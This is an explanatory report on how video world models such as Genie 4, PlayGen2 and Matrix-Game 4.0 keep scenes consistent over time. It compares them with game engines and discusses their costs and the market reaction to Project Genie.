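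Two systems from 2025, WorldMem and Context as Memory, store past frames and choose among them by geometry, for example by the overlap between fields of view (*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, 2025). A frame's age then matters much less than where the camera was pointing.

To calculate the overlap, the system needs the camera's position and direction for every saved frame. The simplest case is a camera that turns on the spot with a 90-degree field of view:

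overlap = max(0, 1 − |θ₁ − θ₂| / 90)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the two views in degrees. Suppose the player saw a red door straight ahead at 0 degrees, turned left to look at some trees at 100 degrees, and is now turning back. At 60 degrees, the current view overlaps the saved frame of the trees by 56% and the frame of the door by 33%, so the trees' frame is still the better match. At 45 degrees, the door reaches the edge of the screen. Its frame now overlaps by 50% and the trees' frame by 39%, so the system fetches the door's frame in time to redraw the door. The result doesn't depend on how long the player looked away.

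The system then places the fetched frames in the context window with the most recent ones, and the model uses them through attention as usual. With 20 recent compressed frames and eight old ones, the model compares each new frame with 28 others instead of the 360 in a full minute.

In the WorldKV experiments described earlier, this kind of selection gave most or all of the benefit of a full history with much less loss of speed.

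Adding memory doesn't always help, though. *Memory Tax* (2026) uses two tests of long-term consistency to compare world models that store raw frames, compressed frames or key-value caches. It suggests that the extra memory operations can cause losses that offset their benefits. For example, a fetched frame may replace a more useful recent one, or compression may remove detail the model needs.

Retrieval by camera position also requires knowing where the camera is. A game engine can supply exact positions for training videos, but in a generated world, how far each key press moves the view depends on the video model. In the tests described earlier, Genie 3's movement often didn't match the keys pressed. If the system records a full turn when the picture has turned only 340 degrees, its overlap figures can be wrong by 22 percentage points.

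Walls are another difficulty because two cameras in neighbouring rooms can have overlapping fields of view despite the wall between them. A method that ignores walls may therefore fetch images of the kitchen when the player is in the bedroom.

The scene may also have changed. If the player opened the red door before walking away, the bank contains frames with the door closed and frames with it open, and they match the returning camera equally well. According to *From Pixels to States* (2026), a newer system, ActWorld, addresses this by keeping the frames that record events that determine an object's later state.

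Finding the right frame may not be enough either. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) reports that the developers of another system, WorldTrace, investigated why autoregressive models lose track of places over long sessions. They concluded that the old content is often still in the cache but "unaddressable", meaning the model can no longer find it. One plausible reason is that each stored key carries a time label, and a model trained on short clips hasn't been trained on labels from a minute ago, a problem that a larger cache wouldn't solve.

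The bank of frames also keeps growing. At the rate in the table, an hour of uncompressed pictures takes about 240 GB, as much as one minute of keys and values. *SWAM* (2026) mentions ReWorld, a system that looks up frames by camera position but limits the size of its memory. A system with such a limit eventually has to discard some places or merge similar frames.

Retrieval mainly reduces forgetting. It can also reduce drift when it fetches an early frame, because early frames contain fewer accumulated errors and give the model better colours to copy. But if the player first found the door in the third minute, the saved frame already contains the errors accumulated by then, and fetching it preserves them.

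### A 3D map beside the video model

A map avoids the problem with walls because it records where surfaces are. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a method called Long-term Spatial Memory, which converts what each frame shows into a 3D representation. When the model generates a new view, the system retrieves the relevant part of that representation.

The basic step, which engineers call unprojection, turns a pixel into a point in space:

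P = C + z · R · K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, z is the estimated distance to the surface (its depth), K describes the lens, and R and C are the camera's orientation and position. In effect, the system follows a line from the camera through the pixel for the estimated distance and puts a coloured point there. It repeats this for many pixels and frames, and the points form a rough map of the scene. One way to use the map is to draw the points from a new camera position and have the video model turn the resulting sketch into a finished frame, filling any gaps.

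NeRFs and Gaussian splatting also store a scene in 3D, but they render the final image directly from the stored scene. When a map serves as memory, the video model still generates the image, so a river can flow while the map keeps its banks in place. This restores some of the guaranteed consistency that DeepMind gave up when it left explicit 3D representations out of Genie 3.

The map's accuracy depends on the depth estimates, because a video frame does not directly record distance. Suppose the red door is 6 metres away and the system estimates 5.5. If the player only turns on the spot, the error is invisible, because the door is still on the correct line from the camera. If the player steps 2 metres to the side, then in a picture 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, the door appears about 19 pixels from where it should be. If a later frame gives a different estimate, the map may show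 two doors half a metre apart.

Moving objects are even harder to map. A dog crossing the lawn would leave a trail of points on the map, like the blur in a long-exposure photograph. The system can leave moving objects out, but then the map can't help it remember them.

VMem is a lighter version of the idea. It indexes past frames with small surface patches called surfels, and fetches the frames closest to the new view. The surfel map can be fairly crude because the details of the scene stay in the frames. An error in the map may make the system fetch a slightly less useful frame, but it doesn't change the layout of the scene.

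A model also has to learn to use its memory. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers working on spatial memory curated their datasets to train and test models on return visits to the same place. Many ordinary videos never include such visits, and a model trained only on those gains little from using its memory during training.

A map is a good way to preserve the layout of a place. It also limits drift in the shapes of static objects, because a wall stored as fixed points can't bend a little more with every frame. It does much less to prevent colour drift, because the points take their colours from generated frames. If the picture was already too saturated when the system recorded a red door, the map keeps the door too red.

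### Compressing the past into a summary

A state-space model maintains a fixed-size summary of everything so far and updates it at every step. In its simplest form:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

The input xₜ is the latest token, hₜ is the summary, and yₜ is what the rest of the network receives from the summary. The matrix A determines how much of the old summary is kept, B how the new token enters it, and C what the network reads out. The network always reads from this summary instead of searching for an old frame, so storage and time per step are the same after an hour as after a second.

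The weakness is that new material gradually crowds out the old. In the earlier illustration, about 1.3 million tokens pass through the network in a minute. If the summary keeps 99.999% of its previous contents with each new token, only about 0.0002% of the first token's contribution is left at the end of the minute. Real state-space models can learn to keep some things longer than others, but they still have to fit everything into the same space.

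Long-Context State-Space Video World Models, a 2025 design, processes the video in blocks, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* calls "block-wise state-space scanning". If the system divided the picture into 25 regions and gave each its own summary, only about 52,000 tokens would pass through each summary in a minute. With the same 99.999% retention, about 60% of the first contribution would survive. But when the camera turns, the red door moves from one region to the next, so another part of the network has to carry information between regions.

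*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) warns that compact, fixed-size memories often limit picture quality, and recommends research on combining them with something that preserves fine detail. The illustrative 37 MB summary is the size of about 13 uncompressed frames but has to represent all 1,440. It might record that there was a red door on the left but lose the crack in its paint. A hybrid could use the summary for the general layout and fetch a saved frame for the crack.

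State-space memory addresses forgetting but probably does the least to reduce drift. Every generated frame changes the memory's summary of past frames, including frames with mistakes, and the system can't later use only the frames without mistakes.

### Things that change out of sight

Old frames and static maps record how a place looked when it was last on camera. That is enough for a wall, but not for a candle that should have burned down while the player was in another room. *From Pixels to States* therefore separates memories of the past from systems that estimate the present. The benchmark WRBench tests whether an unobserved world keeps changing, for example whether the moon continues its orbit, or freezes when the camera turns away.

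PERSIST and Hybrid Memory both estimate the current state of the scene. PERSIST keeps a compressed 3D state of the whole scene, advances it over time, and uses it to generate guide frames for the video model. Hybrid Memory tracks moving subjects while they are out of view. World Observer generates additional views from other positions so that at least one view always covers the relevant part of the scene. This requires generating video that the user never sees.

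*SWAM* avoids that computation in worlds with several players. Its state model predicts every player's next state from the last 40 states and actions, without drawing what the off-screen players see. Predicting a few numbers per character takes much less computation than generating another video stream, but those numbers cover only what the designers chose to track. If the state includes a character's position but not his hat, the hat's appearance still depends on the video model's memory.

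A correct record of the world also has to affect the images the model generates. AnimeGamer predicts an explicit game state at every step, but *From Pixels to States* points out that this state doesn't directly control what the model generates. The state could list a door as closed while the screen shows it open.

These methods deal with a form of forgetting that a longer context window can't fix, because no past frame shows what happened out of view. They may also reduce drift in a world's rules if the state changes reliably. But a learned state model can make its own mistakes and then build on them.

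A world model's working data is normally lost when a session ends. *Persistent Computational State* proposes that the software running the model should save this data between sessions, which could also let several users share a world. Project Genie currently generates a world again from its prompts when a user returns, so a saved state would help users who want to revisit the same place.

### Keeping track of events in words

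Some information is easier to store as text. "The red door is locked and the key is in the well" takes up about 50 bytes, and a language model can keep it for as long as the session runs. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a design called GLP, in which a language model handles long-term memory and reasoning and a diffusion model draws the pictures.

In such a system, the language model plans what should happen next and instructs the video model. If the user sets fire to a kitchen, the plan might include smoke, then sprinklers, then people leaving the room. The video model alone might generate convincing flames that later disappear, because a kitchen without a fire is also a plausible picture.

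Text is a poor way to record how things look. A thousand words could describe the main features of a street, but the video model could draw many different streets that fit the description. The language model's notes are also based on generated frames. If a door has already vanished from those frames, the notes may describe a house without a door, which will then reinforce the mistake.

Planning therefore helps with forgotten events and, to some extent, with drift in the rules. It would not stop colours from becoming garish unless the language model could detect and correct the change.

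### Rival systems that run for minutes

The longest-running systems of 2026 are easy to overrate. There is better evidence that Rollout-Marginal Distillation can run for 500 seconds than that SolarWM and *LongForcing* can run for hours. But that evidence covers only the stability of the picture, not memory of places that have left the view.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* sets a stricter standard, under which the same objects should still be in the same places at the end of a video. The durations measured by that standard are much shorter than the advertised ones. The memory scores for Genie 3, Lyra 2.0 and Happy Oyster cover sessions of at most 60 seconds, and most *WorldProbe* sessions also lasted 60 seconds or less.

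Benchmarks of long-term memory in video world models are becoming more common. *Persistent Computational State* lists four that appeared within eight weeks of each other.

### Genie 4

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers could use it at first. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November and to developers a day later, through the Gemini API, which lets other software use Google's models. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) advertises 720p worlds, the same resolution as Genie 3's, with sound and real-time controls.

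Sound is the most obvious addition, since Genie 3's worlds were silent. Genie 4 generates music, background noise and speech, and characters can talk with the user. Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, explained that one model predicts sound and picture together, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网. In the earlier notation, with m for sound, the step becomes:

p(xₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, m₁, …, mₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

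This makes it easier to match the sound of a footstep to the moment the foot lands than it would be if a separate system added sound to each finished frame. Sound doesn't make a world last longer by itself, and the model has to keep it consistent too, since a character's voice could drift just as his face can. DeepMind lists the accuracy of real-time audio among the model's limitations.

As with Genie 3's typed events, users can change a world while it is running, for example by moving the camera or adding a character. 虎嗅网 describes a demonstration that began with a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The user typed that a porcupine walked past and that the mouse grew wings and flew. The mouse took off and landed on a coffee cup, while a row of porcupines walked behind it. The result was lively, but it seems to have included more porcupines than the user requested.

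Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating images and video, is one of two Gemini models that support the simulation. DeepMind says it anchors the appearance and behaviour of things in the real world, but hasn't explained how, so it isn't clear whether Omni contributes during training, during play or both. Anchoring might reduce drift by keeping people and objects realistic, but it wouldn't ensure that a house still looks the way it did when the user saw it a minute ago.

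Gemini 3.8 Flash is the planner. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a guiding agent that monitors the incoming frames, plans steps and checks whether the simulation has completed them. In the kitchen example, it could prompt for smoke, wait until smoke appears, and then prompt for the sprinklers. This feedback loop can catch a missing event that a fixed script would skip.

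But the loop has to keep up with the user. If the planner took one second to respond and the world ran at Genie 3's 24 frames per second, its advice would be 24 frames out of date. That delay is short enough for a spreading fire but too long for deciding whether a ball has hit a wall.

DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 4 also retrieves old frames, builds a map or keeps a recurrent summary. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, told reporters at a briefing to expect more "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation. Code could store exact facts, such as a score or the position of a key, better than video or prose. Kulkarni was talking about the future, so his remark doesn't show that Genie 4 already stores its worlds this way.

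### One minute or two

The published figures for Genie 4's duration conflict. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. According to 虎嗅网, The Verge gave the same figure. Both may well have got it from the same Google briefing, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

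DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 lists a shorter limit, "around a minute of continuous interaction, rather than extended sessions". Different definitions alone can't easily explain the discrepancy, because if a user can interact with a world for only about a minute, nobody can observe it staying consistent for two minutes.

The two-minute figure may be a session limit for testers. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, describes it as the length of a single simulation, up from about one minute. The one-minute "predecessor's limit" for Genie 3 matches Project Genie's original 60-second sessions, which suggests that the new figure is also a session limit. Google DeepMind (2025) had claimed more for Genie 3 in its August 2025 announcement, which listed "a few minutes of continuous interaction, rather than extended hours".

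Read literally, DeepMind's stated limits became shorter from Genie 3 to Genie 4, although the press reported that they had doubled. Genie 4's added realism and sound may make long sessions more expensive, or DeepMind may have chosen more cautious wording. Google also raised Genie 3's session limit to three minutes when it opened Genie 4 to subscribers, which suggests that Genie 4 isn't a straightforward replacement for people who mainly want longer sessions.

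The product page is the more reliable source for now. It comes from the developer and gives a less flattering figure than the press does. It also mentions access for subscribers and developers, which shows that DeepMind has edited it since the November release. But the company may have updated the access details without updating the time limit, so two minutes could still be right for some users. Neither figure comes with a published test.

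DeepMind also warns that visual details and object permanence (whether an object continues to exist when out of view) can "shift or drift over time". It says this is more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Problems in longer simulations suggest drift, and problems when moving around suggest forgetting. Edits cause a different problem, because the new text may contradict the frames that the model's output is supposed to match.

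### Early tests of Genie 4

Early users have mostly shown how much the model can do in a short time. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, typed one sentence describing a neo-Gothic brutalist city inhabited by robots and horses. According to 杨, he had a virtual city within a minute, then added a dragon and a friendly otter. Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, explored a city in a demo she jokingly called "GTA Waymo". These examples are good evidence that live edits work but weak evidence about memory, since neither account mentions returning to an earlier place.

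Popular AI collected several comments from the forum Hacker News by viewers who looked for mistakes in Google's own footage. One viewer reported that a second castle appears in a dragon scene as the camera moves, and another that a castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who starts without a helmet reportedly has one later.

The tower is the most interesting case because it changes within only about 11 seconds of video. If Genie 4's memory goes as far back as Genie 3's, the earlier view should still have been available, so a short memory is unlikely to explain the change. The shape may have drifted, or the model may have had the right frames and failed to use them. However, DeepMind notes that it shortened the demonstration sequences. If a cut falls within those 11 seconds, more time passed in the simulation than in the video.

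The helmet is harder to interpret because Google's prompt asks for a male driver without a helmet and a female passenger with one. If the driver gained the helmet, the model contradicted both the prompt and its earlier frames. If the passenger did, the model corrected an earlier mistake, but the viewer still sees an inconsistency.

Popular AI rightly treats these viewer comments as observations rather than a controlled test. Viewers tend to remember the objects that changed shape and overlook those that didn't, so the comments can't give a failure rate. They do show that visible inconsistencies remained even in footage Google selected to promote the model.

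## What a game engine does that Genie does not

Keeping the scenery consistent is only one of a game engine's jobs, and a longer memory would help Genie with few of the others. Even if Genie 4 kept every castle tower the same shape, a studio would still have to make most of a game by other means.

### The engine's loop

An engine repeats a short cycle for as long as the game runs. Godot's *Idle and Physics Processing*, from the manual of a free engine, gives the basic order: in each frame, the game updates its state and then draws it. In the notation used earlier:

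sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the game state and a is the player's input. F stands for the rules and physics, and R draws the frame x. The frame doesn't appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so the engine can discard it once the player has seen it. Unlike in Genie, a badly drawn frame can't damage the next one.

Suppose a player presses "jump" under a ledge. The engine reads the key press, and the game's rules check that the character is standing on the ground and give him an upward speed. The physics code moves him a little way and tests for collisions. If his head has hit the ledge, it stops his rise. The engine then draws him in his new position and starts again.

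The order varies. In each frame, Unity runs physics first, then input, then most of the game's own logic, according to LogRocket's *Update vs. FixedUpdate vs. LateUpdate in Unity*. Unity also lets developers rearrange the loop, for example so that a car's engine code always runs before its steering code.

Game engines usually update physics at a fixed rate, regardless of how many frames the computer draws. Godot's default is 60 times a second. Without a fixed rate, an object's motion could depend on the computer's speed. Suppose a simple program updates a falling ball's speed and then its position n times a second. In the first second the ball falls ½g(1 + 1/n), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That is 4.99 metres with 60 updates and 5.07 metres with 30, so the ball would fall 8 centimetres further on a computer that managed only 30.

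### A chest opened in minute 2

Suppose a player opens a chest in minute 2, takes a silver key and comes back in minute 40. An engine could store everything it needs in a record like this one:

| Field | Value | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest number | 17 | 2 bytes |
| Open | Yes | 1 byte |
| Contents | Nothing | 1 byte |
| Time opened | 120 seconds | 4 bytes |

The game engine's record of chest 17 takes up eight bytes, and it stays that size however long the player is away. The chest's shape and position are already in the game's files. When the player returns, the engine looks up the record and draws the chest open and empty.

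A video model would have to look back 38 minutes, or 54,720 frames at 24 frames per second. Genie 3's visual memory covers about 1,440 frames. With the small network from the earlier illustration, the keys and values for 38 minutes would take up about 9 terabytes. Fetching one saved picture of the open chest would require only 2.8 megabytes uncompressed, still about 350,000 times the size of the engine's record.

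The picture might not be enough, either. If the lid falls shut by itself, the empty chest looks exactly like a full one, and the model has to work out from the earlier theft that the key is gone. If the game refills its chests after 30 minutes, the engine subtracts the time the chest was opened from the current time, gets 38 minutes and puts in a new key. No past frame shows that key, so even a model with a perfect memory would also have to know the rule and keep track of the time to get this right.

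Current video generators handle hidden facts poorly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test with 50 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair began with the same picture and the same action, but a hidden difference should have led to different endings. When prompted with only the rules, the best of 11 generators got both endings right in 32% of the pairs. These were general video generators, so the result doesn't measure Genie's performance, but Genie also has no separate record of hidden facts.

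### What a longer memory would and wouldn't fix

| Function | Would a longer memory supply it? | What else is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting state | Partly | A record of things that are hidden or change out of view |
| Saving and loading | No | A way to store the memory and restart from it |
| Exact rules and scores | No | Reliable counting and rules that always apply |
| Identical results from identical inputs | No | Fixed random numbers and repeatable arithmetic |
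| Several players in one world | No | One state that all the players share |
| Fine control of timing | No | Faster responses and a way to schedule outcomes |
| Debugging | No | Variables and rules that a developer can read |
| Running on the player's machine | No, it would make this harder | A smaller or more efficient model |

PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here* (2025) remarked that for decades ordinary games have been able to remember more than a minute of information. They can also save it to a file. Genie 4 works from a rolling window of frames, builds no lasting 3D assets and can't resume a session once it has ended, according to *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. Google could presumably save that window and reload it, but if the window covered only the last minute, a player who saved in minute 40 would get back only that minute and lose anything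 earlier.

Rules are a harder problem. *From Pixels to States* uses the action game *Black Myth: Wukong* as an example. When the player presses the attack key, the engine checks the character's stamina and whether the boss is open to attack, then determines whether the blow lands before drawing anything. The same blow may wound the boss or kill him, depending on how much health he has left. If he starts with 100 points and each hit removes seven, the fifteenth hit kills him, although the previous fourteen may look the same. A video model with a long memory could refer back to all fourteen, but it would still have to count them to show the boss dying on the correct hit.

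Identical results matter for replays, speedrunning contests and debugging, but engines don't provide them automatically. Unity warns that developers generally can't rely on the order in which the same function runs for different objects, so anyone who needs exact repeats has to control that order and any random numbers. Genie picks each frame at random from many plausible ones. In principle, a developer with full access to the model could make its worlds repeatable by fixing the random numbers and the order in which the chips do their arithmetic, though this wouldn't make the worlds' rules correct.

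A game engine keeps one state for all players and draws it from each player's camera. If two friends each started a Genie world from the same prompt, one might find a key in the chest and the other a crown. Genie 3 had trouble simulating several characters in one place. On its Genie 4 product page, Google DeepMind still describes interactions between users, independent agents and shared environments as an ongoing research challenge.

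*From Pixels to States* distinguishes control latency, the time before the view responds to a key press, from consequence latency, the time before an action has its effect. Control latency should be as short as possible, while consequence latency should be correct for the action. A sword stroke has a wind-up and a recovery, and a wound that appears before the sword arrives looks wrong. The survey finds that researchers have worked on shortening delays but have left the model to produce any plausible timing for outcomes.

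Genie 4 is slow to respond to players. On a fast connection, it takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to keys and one to two seconds to respond to typed changes, 凤凰网科技 reports, citing Google's guidance for developers. In a game running at 60 frames per second, the delay on keys would last 12 to 30 frames. PC Gamer's writer doubted that generative AI could manage the precision designers need to make a parry feel good. If a player had to parry within a fifth of a second, the moment would have passed before they saw any response.

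When something goes wrong in a game engine, a developer can inspect the running game to find the cause. Unity's Profiler shows how much of each frame's time is spent on drawing, animation and game logic. If chest 17 won't open, the developer can pause the game, read the chest's record and find the line of code that should have changed it. Genie has no such record, so a developer can reword the prompt and try again, but can't tell whether the new wording fixed the fault or the model happened to generate something better.

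Genie 4 also depends on a good connection to Google's data centres in the United States. Controls stutter noticeably once the round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds, which rules out many players in other parts of the world. This difference is probably the least permanent, since smaller video models already run on home computers.

### What an hour of play costs

Google charges developers $17.50 per million tokens for Genie 4's video and sound, or about $6.05 a minute, according to 凤凰网科技. That works out to about 240 billed tokens per frame and about $363 an hour. DeepMind's product page gives a limit of around a minute, so an hour of play would take about 60 separate sessions, each with a new world. Accounts on the third paid tier can run ten sessions at once, so an eleventh player would have to wait.

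These are prices, and Google hasn't published what a minute costs to generate. It could be making a profit or a loss at $6.05.

A gaming PC that draws 500 watts costs 10 cents an hour to run if electricity is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is only a rough comparison, as there is no comparable published figure for an ordinary game, but the Genie hour costs about 3,600 times as much. In August 2025, before developers could buy access to any Genie model, PC Gamer called the cost of generating everything prohibitive at scale, and the price Google has since set supports that.

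The ten cents leaves out the computer, any online servers and the cost of making the game. Genie compares better on that last cost. In *A new era of gaming*, Buser (2026), Google Cloud's global director for games, promotes a tool for prototyping ideas, which he writes once took months and $100,000. That money could run Genie 4 for about 275 hours, which is a lot of exploring for a few designers trying out settings. If a thousand people could play at once, they would use it up in under 17 minutes.

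### Worlds nobody planned

A game engine can draw only what someone has given it. One of DeepMind's prompts for Genie 4 describes a stream of glossy pink satin winding through a meadow, and another describes a landscape in which even the water and the sky are stained glass. In an engine, someone would have to build the meadow, make the cloth ripple and decide how glass water moves, whereas Genie needs only a paragraph of text. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented the diversity of such worlds as Genie 3's main achievement, and no engine produces that diversity by itself.

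But a world can look like a game without working like one. Another of DeepMind's prompts asks for a ski run with route markers and "collectible coin-like targets". A model can draw the coins, and even a counter in the corner, without any underlying system that counts them.

Several research groups therefore combine the two. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) describes systems in which an engine, a simulator or a program holds the state and applies the rules, while a video model turns a rough picture of the scene into a realistic one. In the equations above, these systems keep F and replace R.

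### Engines that hold the state while a model draws

*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Skywork AI and several universities, is the most complete example so far. It divides the work among a simple game engine, a coding agent (a language model that writes and edits programs) and a video model. The engine updates the world and draws it crudely, with a black sky, boxes for buildings and a sphere on a cylinder for each tree. It also lists the objects in view and their states, which a template turns into a caption. The video model generates a detailed frame from the crude picture, the caption and some earlier frames.

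In the paper's example, a player opens a door with nothing planned behind it, and the agent invents a storage room with a locked iron chest in the corner. The agent registers the chest with the engine, which from then on stores the chest's state and determines whether it opens. This partly answers the point about unplanned worlds, because the system can invent the chest during play and still have it in minute 40.

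Matrix-Game 4.0 runs at 60 frames per second on one RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for home computers, and takes 112 milliseconds to respond to a key press. Its resolution is 864 × 480, well below Genie's. The first version of the model ran at 4.5 frames per second with a delay of more than a second. Much of the gain came from removing noise in one step instead of four and from using a much smaller decoder to turn compressed frames back into pictures.

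Zhang and colleagues compare it with four other systems that draw structured or programmed worlds:

| System | Delay | Resolution | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 0.11 seconds | 864 × 480 | One home graphics card |
| StreamRender-H3 | about 0.5 seconds | 1344 × 768 | Eight data-centre chips |
| AgentGarten | about 0.9 seconds | 832 × 480 | One data-centre chip |
| Magpie | about 1.6 seconds | 1280 × 768 | One data-centre chip |
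| Code World Model (streaming) | about 10 seconds | 1344 × 768 | One data-centre chip |

The comparison slightly favors Matrix-Game. Three of the other systems produce more than twice as many pixels per frame, and the researchers estimated some of the other systems' delays from published figures instead of measuring them during play.

The coding agent also changed the rules of existing games on request, and the engine enforces such rules exactly. The agent gave a shooter game a shield that breaks after enough damage, and turned a driving game into a pursuit in which the player has to stay close to another car for five seconds.

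The pictures are less reliable. The video model can use only its last 80 frames, a few reference frames and three older ones chosen by camera position, so the chest will be open when it should be, but the scratches on its lid may have moved. The published tests last 40 seconds and include sample frames but no scores for them. The team also trained a separate video model for each game, using more than 1,700 hours of paired footage in total from four kinds of scene, so the castle shooter's model would probably do poorly if a player asked for a stained-glass ocean.

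*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* mentions a similar split in Fight World Model, where a program determines what happens in a *Street Fighter II* fight and a video model draws it. The developers can change how much damage a punch does without retraining the video model.

### Models that learn the state

Other researchers keep an explicit state but have a model learn how it changes. *Marionette* (2026) represents the physical arrangement of the scene with 276 numbers. One network predicts the next set of numbers, a fixed program turns them into a moving outline, and a second network fills in the appearance.

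*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for *Doom*. Two of the researchers had also worked on Matrix-Game 4.0. PlayGen2 stores the walls as a 3D grid and keeps a table of the player, monsters, projectiles and items. One network updates the grid and the table, and another draws the view. The drawn frames never feed back into the state, so drawing a wall badly can't remove it from the grid.

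This kept the pictures stable in ten-minute runs. PlayGen2 stayed between 0.41 and 0.44 on the LPIPS scale, where lower means closer to the real game. An older system that works only from past frames started slightly better, at 0.38, but had worsened to 0.69 by the fifth minute. Monsters near the player also keep moving when he looks away and can attack from behind. Monsters farther away stay in the table but stand still until he returns.

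PlayGen2's rules are less reliable than its memory. Over ten minutes, between 5% and 7% of the player's encounters with obstacles and landings ended with his body sunk deep into something solid. An ordinary engine's collision code would push him back out, but PlayGen2 has no such code. Monsters are supposed to hunt the player, but in a separate test they reached a stationary player within the time allowed in only 55% of cases. PlayGen2 has largely solved lasting state for its small world but still gets exact rules wrong, which is good evidence that the two are separate problems. The researchers added ordinary code to handle health and death.

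They also built a two-player version without further training by having two copies of the model exchange the players' positions. Each copy treated the other player as a monster. The generated views correctly showed or omitted the opponent 96% of the time.

All of this runs on a MacBook Pro, though at only five to seven frames per second and 160 × 120 pixels. The model learned from about 500 hours of play on a single *Doom* map. It handled the layouts of seven maps outside its training data nearly as well, but drew them in the style of the training map.

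### AI tools that build ordinary games

A developer can avoid the memory problem by using AI to make the game and an engine to run it. Once the AI has written the code and built the chest, the chest is stored in the game's data like any other object, and the player's computer doesn't need a video model.

Google was selling this approach the same week Moufarek said one couldn't yet make a game with Genie. Buser describes several products built on Google's cloud. Atlas has AI agents that assemble the steps of 3D production inside Unreal Engine and Unity. Dreamlands turns a written description into a textured 3D world in minutes and exports it to the same engines. Élisa Interactive's plugin arranges scenes in Roblox from objects the creator already has, and reportedly cuts a typical job from 17 minutes to under 20 seconds. These figures come from the vendors, and a finished game needs much more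 than a furnished scene.

Other companies promise to generate whole games. Unity is working on such tools, according to Carcasole, and GDC's *Create Playable Games by Chatting with AI* (2026) lists a demonstration by the start-up Tesana, whose founders offered to show playable worlds, with characters and game mechanics, made from prompts in minutes. The programme entry doesn't specify how long Tesana's games last or how often their code fails, but a developer can at least read faulty code and correct it.

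Such tools can also work while the game is running. In *YOU vs Zombies*, which the studio 10Six Games planned to release in summer 2026, a player describes a hero, such as a fire-breathing ballerina, and Google's models create the character in the studio's art style. The hero then enters a world that people built by hand.

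## Whether such tools can make hit games

Google released Project Genie on Thursday 29 January 2026. By Friday afternoon, shares in games companies had fallen, with Take-Two down 10%, Roblox more than 12% and Unity 21%, as Kachwala (2026) reported in *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* for Reuters. The product that alarmed investors generated silent 60-second worlds and had no way to keep score. Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, also thought the market had overreacted, but mostly for reasons other than the 60-second limit.

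### The sell-off and the recovery

Shares in other games companies fell too. Insider Gaming's *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement* lists a drop of almost 9% for CD Projekt, the Polish company behind *The Witcher*, and Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) puts Nintendo's drop at around 8.7%. Unity's shares fell furthest. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* reports that they closed at $38.40 before the sell-off and fell as low as $27.80 the next day. The article calls this a drop of 35%, but the prices it reports work out to a drop of 28%.

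Unity and Roblox shares began to rebound before the market opened on Monday, while CD Projekt fell for a third straight session, according to ChannelNews' *AI Hype Hits Gaming Stocks, But Experts Say Risk Overstated*. Take-Two's shares were still down 12% when it reported its quarterly results in early February. Net bookings, a measure of sales, were $1.76 billion, above the company's highest forecast of $1.6 billion, according to The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*.

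By October the three American companies' share prices had moved in different directions. The October prices below come from Moadel (2026), *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders*.

| Company | Fall just after the release | Price before the release | Price on 7 October | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unity | 21%, and 28% at the lowest point | $38.40 | $46.57 | 21% higher |
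| Take-Two | 10–12% | about $239 | $201.90 | about 16% lower |
| Roblox | 12–13% | about $76 | $43.87 | about 42% lower |

Unity's shares more than recovered, even though Unity makes a game engine and should have suffered most if Genie were about to replace engines. Some of the gain came that same morning, when Unity announced a partnership with Google, but without that morning's rise the shares would still have been about 17% above their January price.

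We can learn little about Genie from these later prices, because too much else happened. Roblox lost $9 billion of its value in one day in August after it admitted to steering fewer children towards viral games that made quick money, as Gach (2026) reported in *Wall Street Punishes Roblox For Directing Kids To Better Games*. Nintendo's shares fell as much as 11% on 4 February, within a week of Genie's release, but Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026) attributes that to disappointing earnings and sharply rising memory chip prices. Take-Two fell almost 4% on 19 November, the day it released *Grand Theft Auto VI* (GTA VI), even though the game scored 99 on the review site Metacritic. Phillips (2026), in *Take-Two Stock Just Sank Almost 4% on the Day GTA VI Launched*, notes that hedge funds had bet on such a drop and that the whole market was down about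 2%.

The January falls are easier to link to Genie because they followed it quickly and hit many games companies at once. They show what investors feared, but not whether the fear was reasonable. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) places them in a wider pattern that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls the "AI Whateverpocalypse", in which a new AI product sets off heavy selling in whichever industry it relates to.

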